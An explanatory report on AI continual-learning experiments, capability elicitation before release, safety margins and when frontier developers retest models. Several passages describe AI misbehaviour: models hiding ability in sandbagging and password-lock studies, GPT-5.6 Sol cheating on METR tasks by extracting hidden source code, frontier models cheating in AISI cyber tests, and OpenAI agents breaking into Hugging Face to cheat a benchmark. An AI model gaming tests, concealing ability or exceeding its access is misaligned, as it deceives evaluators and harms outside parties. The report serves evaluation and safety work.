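As an invented example, take two rules that come up four times each. The wiped learner spends 8 on every puzzle, so *U*₀ is 50%. Perfect memory would spend 8 on the first puzzle for each rule and nothing on the other six, an average of 2, so *U*\* is 12.5% and Λ is 37.5 points. Suppose the real learner spends 8 on each first puzzle and 4 on each return. Its average is 5, or 31.25% of the budget, and

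*L* = (50 − 31.25)/37.5 = 0.5

It has learned half of what it could have. If it then uses 9 units on each unseen puzzle and its wiped version uses 10, *S*-held is 0.1.

A learner can't raise these scores just by being a better puzzle solver, because that would help its wiped version equally.

### Familiar rules and new ones

Lenton and colleagues ran most of their tests on two models, the small Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash, usually in Prime Agent. They added two simple programs for comparison. The demonstration cache stores every demonstration the learner has bought and replays it free when the rule returns. The program library asks the model to write a program for each rule, checks it against the demonstrations, and runs it first the next time. The results, with 95% intervals, were:

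| Learner | *S*-seen (familiar rules) | *S*-held (unseen rules) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Prime Agent as shipped | −0.01 [−0.04, 0.03] | −0.01 [−0.05, 0.03] |
| Qwen, demonstration cache | 0.37 [0.26, 0.51] | −0.01 [−0.05, 0.03] |
| Qwen, program library | 0.65 [0.46, 0.86] | 0.03 [−0.02, 0.09] |
| Qwen, trained weights | 0.57 [0.48, 0.67] | 0.29 [0.23, 0.35] |
| GLM, Prime Agent as shipped (three runs) | 0.25 [0.17, 0.33] | 0.08 [0.03, 0.12] |
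| GLM, Prime Agent with expert guidance | 0.74 [0.64, 0.84] | 0.07 [−0.02, 0.16] |
| GLM, demonstration cache | 0.44 [0.34, 0.57] | −0.02 [−0.11, 0.06] |
| GLM, program library | 0.81 [0.59, 1.00] | 0.05 [−0.06, 0.14] |

Stored programs eliminate most of the work on familiar rules but almost none of the work on new ones. Of the methods in the table, only training the weights has a large effect on both. GLM's own notes slightly reduced the work on new rules, but this became clear only after many repeated tests.

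Prime Agent as shipped did worse on familiar rules than the demonstration cache, which learns no rules, often because its notes never reached the model. GLM wrote down a rule for all 25 tasks, but the harness listed at most six entries at the start of a session and chose them before the task was known. In 154 puzzles that used a rule GLM had already written down, the list included that rule only 40 times. GLM used 10.6% of its budget when the rule was listed and 23.7% when it wasn't. The 40 puzzles weren't a random sample, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the notes helped when the model saw them.

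The other harnesses lost information differently. With GPT-6 Luna, Prime Agent never saved a global entry in 600 sessions. Hermes loaded its skills reliably, but they mostly contained general advice. OpenClaw's scheduled "dreaming" process is supposed to promote useful notes to the main memory file, but it promoted none because a note must first turn up in several of the agent's own searches.

Expert guidance fixed much of this by telling the agent to write a program for each rule, check it, store it in a particular folder and look there first next time. All three harnesses then had savings of 0.62 to 0.72 on familiar rules with GPT-6 Luna. The wiped versions in the table got the same guidance, so GLM's 0.74 measures the value of what it kept. But a person had to tell it what to keep, so the developers still did part of the work.

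### Whether better notes would have transferred

A library of 160 small functions, such as shifting an object or filling cells, is enough to write all 400 rules from which the stream draws its 25, as well as some of the rules behind the unseen puzzles. An agent that stored those functions might therefore have an advantage on new puzzles.

Lenton and colleagues tried several ways to bring this about. They told GLM to save small reusable functions. It saved 75, but 21 of its 25 programs were a single call to a function containing the whole solution. When they then gave it the correct building blocks, it used them in fewer than one in ten test puzzles, with no measurable savings.

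For Qwen, GLM played the stream and wrote the notes. With every file GLM had stored in its prompt, about 89,000 tokens, Qwen saved 0.64 [0.55, 0.72] on familiar rules, about as much as with trained weights, but only 0.02 [−0.03, 0.07] on unseen rules. Failed retrieval can't explain the result on unseen rules, because all the material was already in the prompt.

The formula also overstates how much can be saved on a new rule. In one set-up where GLM kept nothing between puzzles, it spent 2.60 per unseen puzzle on average. If it has to buy at least one demonstration to find out what a new rule is, it could save at most about 62%, not 100%. The notes still saved well below that maximum.

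### What the training taught

The training method, called DAgger, works by imitation. Qwen plays in Prime Agent, and at each point it reaches, GLM writes the reply it would have given in Qwen's place. After each new puzzle, a program fine-tunes a small set of extra weights on GLM's replies from all the games so far. Including earlier games helps prevent forgetting, and Lenton and colleagues found no measurable loss on rules Qwen hadn't seen for a long time.

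Part of the 0.29 comes from learning to use the harness. Before training, Qwen solved about 19% of the unseen puzzles in Prime Agent but 31% in a plain loop with no tools. About two-thirds of its test puzzles in the harness ended because it failed to write an action the software could read. After training, it solved 49%, so it also got better at the puzzles themselves. The saving on unseen rules is roughly 18% when measured against the plain loop instead of the untrained model in the harness.

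A system trained with DAgger also learns only partly from its own work. Qwen's play determined which situations came up, but a stronger model with a page of expert advice supplied the answers. When the researchers trained Qwen only on whether it had won, progress stalled after a few early wins, as usually happens in reinforcement learning when most attempts fail.

Learning from only 200 puzzles took about 21,000 replies from GLM and 263 hours of GPU time, and cost around $1,250. Most training phases changed nothing, because the new weights did no better than the old ones on games set aside for checking.

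When a single Qwen model learned from two users' separate puzzles, *S*-held rose to 0.40. Learning from four users brought no further gain (0.39), but retraining on their data with a less restrictive stopping rule raised it to 0.46. A company with millions of customers would have far more varied data. The experiment didn't measure whether one user's private information could reach another.

### The same score with an empty memory

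Lenton and colleagues tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on 120 newly generated levels from 15 ARC-AGI-3 games. The model solved 25.8% of the levels on its own and 65.8% in the Prime Agent harness. Wiping the harness's memory before every level did not change the 65.8% score.

The harness therefore made a large difference, but keeping information from earlier levels had no detectable effect in this test. This fits the earlier results on harnesses, since an agent whose memory is wiped between levels can still use tools and take notes within each level. Someone who saw only the 65.8% and 25.8% figures could easily conclude that the agent was learning from experience. The 40-point gap may not be due entirely to the harness, because the model-only runs went through a different provider.

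These are preprint results, and most come from small or cheap models on the easiest set of puzzles. The main tables use one fixed stream. GLM played twelve variations of it with broadly similar results, but the intervals for the trained weights don't account for differences between training runs. Some of Prime Agent's built-in skills failed to load in the ARC-AGI-1 runs, but replaying several hundred games with them installed made no clear difference. Lenton works for a company that builds agent systems, so he has a stake in the subject. He and his colleagues have released the code and records for others to check.

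### Databases, sales and radio signals

Notes may be less useful for grid puzzles than for most other tasks. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks closer to ordinary work, including software engineering, sales forecasting and monitoring radio channels. Each task has a pattern that an agent can discover only through experience.

In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with confusing table names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It scores higher if it uses fewer queries. Halfway through, the tables change, and the agent has to notice that some of what it learned is now wrong. A common failure was holding on to an incorrect early belief despite feedback.

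Asawa and colleagues also compare each system with a version that starts fresh every time. Their normalised gain is

(score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

so 100% would mean that experience closed the whole gap to a perfect score. Some of the results were:

| Memory | Model | Normalised gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
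| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| Full history in the context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Mem0, which stores and retrieves facts | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| ACE, which maintains a "playbook" | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.8 |

None of the dedicated memory systems clearly improved on keeping the whole history, and some were much worse. The paper goes further and concludes that keeping the whole history beats them. That is true of the top score, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0 did just as well.

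Rewriting notes can even make performance worse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes an experiment in which a model repeatedly consolidated its notes. The notes helped at first, but as the model kept rewriting them, its performance fell below that of a system with no memory.

Experience clearly helped in these work tasks, unlike in most of the unassisted puzzle runs. But the sequences were only tens of problems long, and most would fit in a context window, whereas a year of work would not. Asawa and colleagues tested no method that updates weights, so their results can't show whether training would have worked better.

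### Does a general system have to learn on the job?

*Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) argues that language models can't do the work of human employees because they lack continual learning. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, had spent over a hundred hours building tools to edit transcripts and pick clips, and rated the models 5 out of 10 at these jobs. His human editors also started out imperfect, but they noticed small things and improved. A model could pick up his style during a session but lost it afterward.

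He compares using written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after their first mistake and giving the next one a page of notes. No child would learn to play that way, however good the notes became. He thinks summaries may work for software, which is mostly text, but will fail where much of the skill is hard to put into words. Even in programming, he found that Claude Code would undo an optimisation after compaction because the summary left out the reason for it. In June 2025, he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work on the job as well as a person does.

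*Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that memory based on saved notes and long context will become quite useful during 2026 and 2027, without a new training method, because models are getting better at using notes and at finding information in long inputs. It acknowledges that some models still bring up old notes when they aren't relevant.

People at leading AI companies have also disagreed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the problem might be "not as difficult as it seems", and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel.

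The puzzle results support part of each view. On familiar rules, Qwen did about as well with all 89,000 tokens of GLM's notes in its prompt as it did after training, as supporters of long context would expect. On unseen rules, training helped but the same notes gave no measurable advantage, which is closer to Patel's example of the saxophone student.

His editing example combines two kinds of learning that the experiments separate. One is learning an employer's preferences, which are facts about a particular job that training before release could not supply. Many of these facts, such as which clips did well last month, can be written in a note. The other is getting better at editing material nobody has seen before, which is more like the held-out test. A system could learn an employer's preferences from notes and still depend on its developer to make it a better editor.

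It is less clear that a system must learn on the job to be general. With its memory wiped, GLM solved over 90% of the unseen puzzles in Prime Agent, so a model can handle many new tasks without remembering any earlier ones. Patel's argument is stronger for jobs that depend on months of accumulated detail, but neither benchmark lasts that long. Lenton and colleagues also used no human subjects, so nobody knows how much better a person would get at new puzzles after practising on 200 others.

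## What a test before release can show

Someone testing a model before release can't see the notes it will accumulate in use, the harnesses customers will build for it, or the price of running it a year later. The tester tries one or a few configurations and has to judge from the scores what the model could do in all the others.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A single genuine success shows that a model's weights can do a task within the test's budget. A failure is harder to interpret, because the prompt may have been unclear, the harness may have dropped something the model needed, the budget may have been too small, or the model may have refused or been unlucky. A sound test result is therefore a lower bound on what the weights can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's test score and the best score anyone could get from the same weights.

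Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model possesses a capability if it performs well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability itself. When testing whether a model can translate French words, for example, a tester may ask it to imitate a professional translator but may not paste in a French-English dictionary. To show that a model lacks a capability, the tester would have to show that no reasonable prompt makes it perform well.

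Repeating the test helps only a little, because the result applies only to the configuration tested. If a model fails all 100 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate in that configuration is below about 3%, with 95% confidence.

To claim that a model can do at most so much, a tester needs:

- strong elicitation, so that the best result in the test is close to the best that anyone could get from the weights today
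- a suitable range of tasks, hard enough that the model fails some of them and similar enough to the feared use that those failures are informative
- an assumption about how much tools, harnesses and training methods will improve while people are still using the model

Testers can work on the first two before release. The assumption about future improvements is a forecast, however good the test is.

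### METR's study of GPT-4

In 2024, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, measured how much GPT-4 had gained since its initial training. It assembled 195 fairly easy tasks, such as building a small web server, repairing a faulty one and answering questions that require web research. It first kept a simple harness and changed the weights, from the raw model to the version that OpenAI released in June 2023. Then it kept the June weights and improved the harness, adding tools and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rates, with 95% intervals, were:

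| Weights | Harness | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 after initial training only | simple | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 release | simple | 30% ± 6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 release | METR's most advanced | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training improved the score about as much as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in the most advanced harness. METR's own work added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. METR saw this as tentative evidence that making a model dramatically more capable is hard once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent, though METR still expected substantial room for improvement.

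METR gives reasons why its estimates could be too high or too low. It included some groups of tasks only after a similar agent had solved a few of them, which may exaggerate the differences between agents of roughly that strength. It also spent only a day or two getting the raw model to work. On the other hand, it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's API, it left out several obvious techniques, and few of the tasks resembled dangerous ones. Two publicly available harnesses did noticeably worse than METR's simple one, so a tester who uses an existing harness may underestimate the model.

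METR's results are now mainly of historical interest. Its agents had stopped improving by the limit of 500,000 tokens per task, but The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that the newest models in AISI's 2026 cyber tests scored higher with budgets above 100 million tokens. AISI can't say precisely how much of the benefit of long runs comes from the harness rather than the model. Developers also made large gains in post-training later in 2024, when they used reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models such as o1. METR could not have tried this method through OpenAI's fine-tuning API.

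### Later measurements of the gap

Later estimates of the elicitation gap on software tasks range from roughly zero to about 30 percentage points. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither Claude Opus 4.5 nor GPT-5 did better in its developer's own harness than in METR's default ones. One of METR's harnesses, ReAct, does little more than let the model act, look at the result and act again. But METR tested only software work, and on the ARC-AGI-3 games two memory settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

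A test before release may miss less of what a stronger model can do. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), capable models built harnesses for weaker ones. The gains across 72 runs were large and reliable, but they shrank as the target model got stronger, because it made fewer errors that a harness could correct. Part of the decline comes from the limit on scores, since a model that already scores 90% can gain only 10 points. The same model might gain more from a harness on a harder test.

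UK AISI says that current methods for eliciting a model's capabilities are often inconsistent and transfer poorly across models and tasks. How much a test underestimated last year's model is therefore a weak guide to how much it underestimates this year's.

Readers who rely on published papers will also usually underestimate what the best current systems can do. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites an audit by Gringras and Salahshoor of 4,766 papers that evaluate language models. The median paper was 10.85 points behind the leading systems of its time on Epoch AI's index of general capability. This gap reflects what researchers chose to test and report, so it doesn't measure how much ability is hidden in any one model.

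### Fine-tuning as a test

If a tester suspects that a model can do more than it shows, they can fine-tune it on the task. If a handful of examples produces a large improvement, the model probably had the ability already, because it could hardly have learned it from so few examples. To find out how well this method works, researchers need models with hidden abilities that they planted themselves.

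Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full performance without the password. For coding and maths problems, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. Recovering it on a multiple-choice test took a few hundred examples. Demonstrations from one subject often unlocked others too, even when each subject had its own password.

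Poor demonstrations from a weaker model worked less well. Performance often stayed far below the level that the password revealed, however many examples the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

Reinforcement learning often worked when nobody had good demonstrations but a program could check the answers, provided the locked model already produced some correct answers. One locked model, which imitated a system that was very bad at maths, rarely found a correct solution for the training to reward.

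Sandbagging means concealing ability during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests, and a second team try to identify those two. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, the second team had classified only one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

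Training was much better at drawing out ability than at identifying which models were sandbagging. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in both sandbagging models, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, which led to false alarms. This is a serious problem for a tester trying to detect sandbagging, though one who only wants an upper bound on ability can use the higher score, whatever caused the improvement.

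Training on demonstrations from tasks where the models were not underperforming did not restore the hidden ability, and Greenblatt and colleagues had found much the same with subjects they hadn't locked. A tester therefore needs a correct demonstration of the kind of task where the ability may be hidden. If a model surpasses human experts at that task, there may be no one who can provide one.

It is unclear how far these results apply to abilities that a model hides for other reasons. Taylor and colleagues warn that planted sandbagging may be easier to remove than sandbagging that arises in other ways, and both of their sandbagging models came from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B. The password experiments also don't cover what a model could do with new tools or after long training that teaches it new skills. A tester would have to allow for these gains even if fine-tuning recovered every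 hidden ability.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the missing upper end

Testers can also run out of usable tasks, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which in its version means the length of the software tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Sol often cheated. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness. The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

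| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so the second row barely limits the answer. Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. Counting those attempts as failures assumes that Sol could not have done the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes gives it credit for exploiting faults in the test. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

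METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The upper bound on Sol's capabilities therefore came from outside METR's own test, and partly from Sol's developer, OpenAI, which also had to approve the report before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

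Even without cheating, the tasks were becoming too easy. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique of METR's benchmark, a defender of the benchmark concedes that it has too few long tasks and could not accurately measure even Claude Opus 4.6. AISI has the same difficulty in cybersecurity. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it calculates time horizons. The limit holds the models back enough to preserve the trend line. Without it, AISI says, they succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon.

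Cheating can undermine lower bounds too, so a success is evidence of an ability only once someone has checked how the model achieved it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives AISI's figures for cyber tests, in which nobody had prompted the models to cheat. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

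### The o3 that ARC Prize tested

A careful test may measure a model that customers never receive. In December 2024, OpenAI invited ARC Prize to test a preview of its o3 model on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports a score of 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium on the same semi-private set. OpenAI confirmed that it was a different model from the preview. It could take images as input, was tuned for chat and other products, and had less computing available for each answer. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but did not train the released model on it directly. In the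 notation above, both *w* and *c* changed, and we can't tell from the published scores how much each change mattered.

At high effort, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize kept this result off its leaderboard because there were too few answers. It also warned that the 82% was probably inflated, since the answers returned first were more accurate than the later ones. Counting the missing answers as wrong would give a score of about 30%, which probably understates what the model could do, since many of those runs timed out.

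Results from the o3 preview overstated what customers would get. For Claude Mythos Preview, AISI's first published result understated what Anthropic's partners got, because it came from a weaker checkpoint. A report on a test before release should therefore identify the weights as well as the settings. METR does this for Sol, reporting that OpenAI gave it access to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards.

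### Leaving a margin

A model's dangerous capabilities may be greater than a test shows, so Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, in which protective measures begin at a lower measured level than the one the developer considers dangerous. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed even if the model succeeded only 10% of the time, and treated the threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks.

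The margin should be large enough to cover the gains the developer expects before its next test. Let *d* be the dangerous level, *g* the expected gain and *e* an allowance for measurement error. The developer should then act when the measured score reaches

*a* = *d* − *g* − *e*

Suppose a company decides that a model would be dangerous if it could complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks. The company tests every six months and expects better harnesses and tools to raise a model's score by 2.5 points a month, so *g*, the expected gain between tests, is 15 points. If it allows another 5 points for error, it should require stronger safeguards at 40%. It can release a model that scores 35% with ordinary safeguards, but a model that scores 43% needs stronger ones, even though nobody has seen it reach 60%. If the company tested only once a year, *g* would be 30 points and the action level would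 fall to 25%, so the model that scored 35% would also need stronger safeguards.

The expected gain includes what a skilled user could already get from the weights but the testers missed, and what new methods will add later. Better elicitation reduces the first part, but MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A developer that doesn't want to pay for them can use a larger margin instead.

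This example uses percentage points for convenience, but in practice the number of points a harness can add depends on the starting score. A harness that adds 15 points to a score of 35% can't add 15 points to a score of 95%, because scores stop at 100%. A company that uses a margin in points should therefore estimate the gain from models that score near the action level.

### Forecasting the gain

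Few people have tried to forecast how much a model will improve after release. Eli and Joel, writing for the AI risk organisation SaferAI, tried to turn earlier estimates of compute-equivalent gain into a trend over time. They got only very rough rates of improvement, acknowledged a lot of guesswork, and concluded that the existing data were insufficient. They called for experiments on how well different enhancements combine, and for direct measurements of performance on dangerous tasks instead of conversions into training compute.

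When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it concluded that further development would pose a low risk for the threats it was considering, if trends held. It based this on an "aggressive extrapolation" of the time horizon over the next six months. It could not rule out a sudden departure from the trend, for example after an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power.

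Differences between estimates of the growth rate matter more in longer forecasts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on its older set of tasks. At those rates, a 10-hour horizon would grow to about 26 or 22 hours in six months, and to about 480 or 210 hours in two years. A developer that tests often can therefore tolerate considerable disagreement about the trend.

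These trends compare successive models, so they include the effects of new training. They are useful to a developer that plans to keep training its model. If the weights stay fixed, the trends probably overstate the gain, and experiments that improve only the harness, tools or budget are better evidence.

### When there is no next test

The margin in the example covers the period until the company's next test, when the company can add safeguards or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights can do neither for copies people have downloaded. The margin then has to cover what anyone might do with the model while it remains useful, including removing its refusals and training it for harmful tasks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says tests of an open-weight model should cover a reasonable range of such changes.

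In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report a test they ran before OpenAI released gpt-oss. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity, and did not release the resulting models. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They criticise the safety tests of other recent open-weight releases for studying only the released version, for example by counting how often it refuses unsafe requests.

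Overall, the modified model performed worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the "High" level in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the modified model did not reach that level in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

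On one of the biology tests, the released version of the model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version scored above the human experts. Testing only the released version would not have shown how much the model knew.

This study comes closest of those described here to establishing an upper bound, but only for the methods available in August 2025. A group with better methods might get more out of the same weights. The result was less clear-cut in four outside biology evaluations, where the modified model did about as well as o3. The researchers also worked from a near-final checkpoint rather than the exact weights that OpenAI released.

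### The objection that any margin will do

If a developer has to leave a safety margin for enhancements that nobody has invented yet, there is no evidence to show how large that margin should be. A critic can always imagine a larger gain and ask for a margin that would block every release, including harmless ones, while a developer that wants to release its model can argue for a tiny one. The choice of margin would then decide whether the model is released, whatever the test found.

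The developer can limit the margin to gains that a specified group of users, with specified resources, could make in a set period. It can then compare the gain it assumes with those that researchers have measured. On software tasks, the gaps described above reach about 30 points, so a proposal to allow 60 points for harness changes over six months would need a special reason. Harness changes have produced larger gains on unfamiliar games, so a larger margin would be easier to justify there. The developer can also check its forecast later. If the company in the example expects a gain of 15 points but the same weights have gained 25 after six months, it should use a larger margin next time.

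Davidson and colleagues add that developers may need a smaller buffer if they monitor how people use a model through the API and can stop risky enhancements. A developer could therefore justify a smaller buffer by showing that its monitoring works, but not for a model whose weights it has published.

The reply is weaker without a usable measurement to start from. METR's upper limit for Sol was 40 hours, 11,400 hours or no figure it considered reliable, depending on how it treated the cheating, and no margin can correct for that. The developer that estimates the gain also has a conflict of interest, because it usually wants to release the model. It could reduce that problem by publishing its margin and the evidence for it before it sees the score.

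## When a released system has to be tested again

A safety margin covers only the gains a developer expects before its next test, so the developer also has to decide when that test is due. Companies and lawmakers have based the timing on further training, elapsed time, jumps in ability, new tools or harnesses, wider access, and accidents.

To compare these rules, suppose a model completes 30% of a set of AI research tasks before release. (Anthropic and OpenAI both treat the automation of AI research as a serious risk.) Three months later, its developer changes how the harness handles memory, and the model completes 60% with the same weights and under the same product name. A jump this large is realistic, since two memory settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

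### Six triggers

| Trigger | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| More training compute | long further training, larger models | harnesses, tools, saved notes, price cuts, cheap fine-tuning |
| Elapsed time | any change, eventually | whatever happens between two dates |
| Measured jump in capability | any change that moves a test the developer already runs | gains on tasks outside that test |
| New harness or tool | changes to the developer's own product | new weights, longer runs, harnesses that customers build |
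| Wider access | published weights, a fine-tuning service, new groups of users | gains by people who already had access |
| Incident | failures that nobody thought to test for | abilities that nobody has yet misused, or whose misuse nobody noticed |

Training compute is easy to count, but it measures the developer's effort rather than the result. The harness case involved no training compute, and a change to the weights can produce a large gain with very little, as with the step-by-step verifier described earlier.

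Testing on a fixed schedule catches the harness change, but only after a delay. If tests are six months apart and improvements arrive at a steady rate, each improvement goes untested for an average of three months.

A capability trigger is based on what people are worried about, but it is circular, because the developer has to test the system to learn whether it needs testing. The usual answer is to run a cheap test after every change and an expensive one if the score changes. This works only if the cheap test is sensitive enough, and Anthropic's first tests of its new Claude Code prompt were not.

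Wider access may make *B*(*t*), the best score anyone has shown, rise faster, because more people, some with bad intentions, will be looking for better configurations. It does not change the score of any given configuration.

A developer can respond very quickly to an incident. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts how OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. After the break-in, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped its research clusters from running frontier models that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume.

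### How companies replaced their numbers

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or three months of accumulated post-training enhancements. Growth in effective compute is the growth in training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods, so a developer that triples both has increased effective compute ninefold. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The harness change would not have triggered a new test under either compute threshold. It would have under Anthropic's three-month limit, but under Google DeepMind's only if a better harness counted as "fine-tuning progress".

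Anthropic found it hard to keep to a three-month testing interval. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) records that one round of evaluations finished three days late and that some evaluations left out basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting. In October 2024 the company doubled the interval to six months, because the shorter one had pushed its teams to test more often but less thoroughly.

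That is a fair reason, since a rushed test can badly underestimate a model. But a longer interval also leaves more time for gains. At the 2.5 points a month assumed in the earlier safety margin example, three extra months add 7.5 points to the expected gain. The developer should then bring in stronger safeguards at a score 7.5 points lower, unless the better test reduces error by as much. In the same revision, Anthropic instead replaced its fixed sixfold buffer with informal estimates of future gains, explaining that the science of evaluations could not yet support a precise figure.

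Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets deadlines for reports but not for tests. It requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model that was publicly available on a date up to 30 days before publication, and gives evidence about each model's capabilities and safeguards. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use could pose much greater risks of sabotage or automated research.

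This policy doesn't clearly cover the harness case. The rule for separate analyses applies when Anthropic deploys a model, and here the model is the same. On a narrow reading, the change could wait up to six months for the next Risk Report, and the policy doesn't require that report to use evidence from the new harness. The rule also compares a model with all analysed models, so if a better harness doubles an older model's score but leaves it behind the newest model, the policy doesn't require a separate analysis. This makes sense if both models have equally strong safeguards, but they may not. Anthropic passes the requests it blocks on Claude Fable 5.2 to older models.

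OpenAI's rules cover the case more directly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address. Its examples include:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
- any agentic system that substantially advances what AI can do, including significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use
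- a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features, if it makes the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable
- small updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

A harness that doubles a model's score on research tasks probably belongs in the second or third group. But if OpenAI already has safeguards for the level the model has now reached, the framework doesn't require anything new. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, settles doubtful cases.

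OpenAI's framework has no fixed baseline for judging an increase in capability, so a series of small updates could add up to a large increase without triggering a new test. Suppose six updates to the harness each raise a model's score by five points. No single update is a significant increase, but together they raise the score from 30% to 60%. A developer could catch the cumulative increase by comparing each new configuration with the last one it fully tested, instead of with the previous update.

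Google DeepMind also dropped its numbers. The February 2025 version of its framework called for regular evaluations, and additional ones for models that might show an exceptional increase in capability. Testers were also supposed to give a model harnesses and other aids, so that the first test would cover systems people are likely to build with the model later. This reduces the need for a retest, but it depends on testers predicting the later harnesses well. In September 2025, the company extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models that could speed up AI research.

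All three companies have therefore replaced numbers that outsiders could check with their own judgements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. On "risk treatment", which covers safeguards and continuous monitoring, the median was 21%. A company that matched the best policy on each criterion in that category would have scored 54%.

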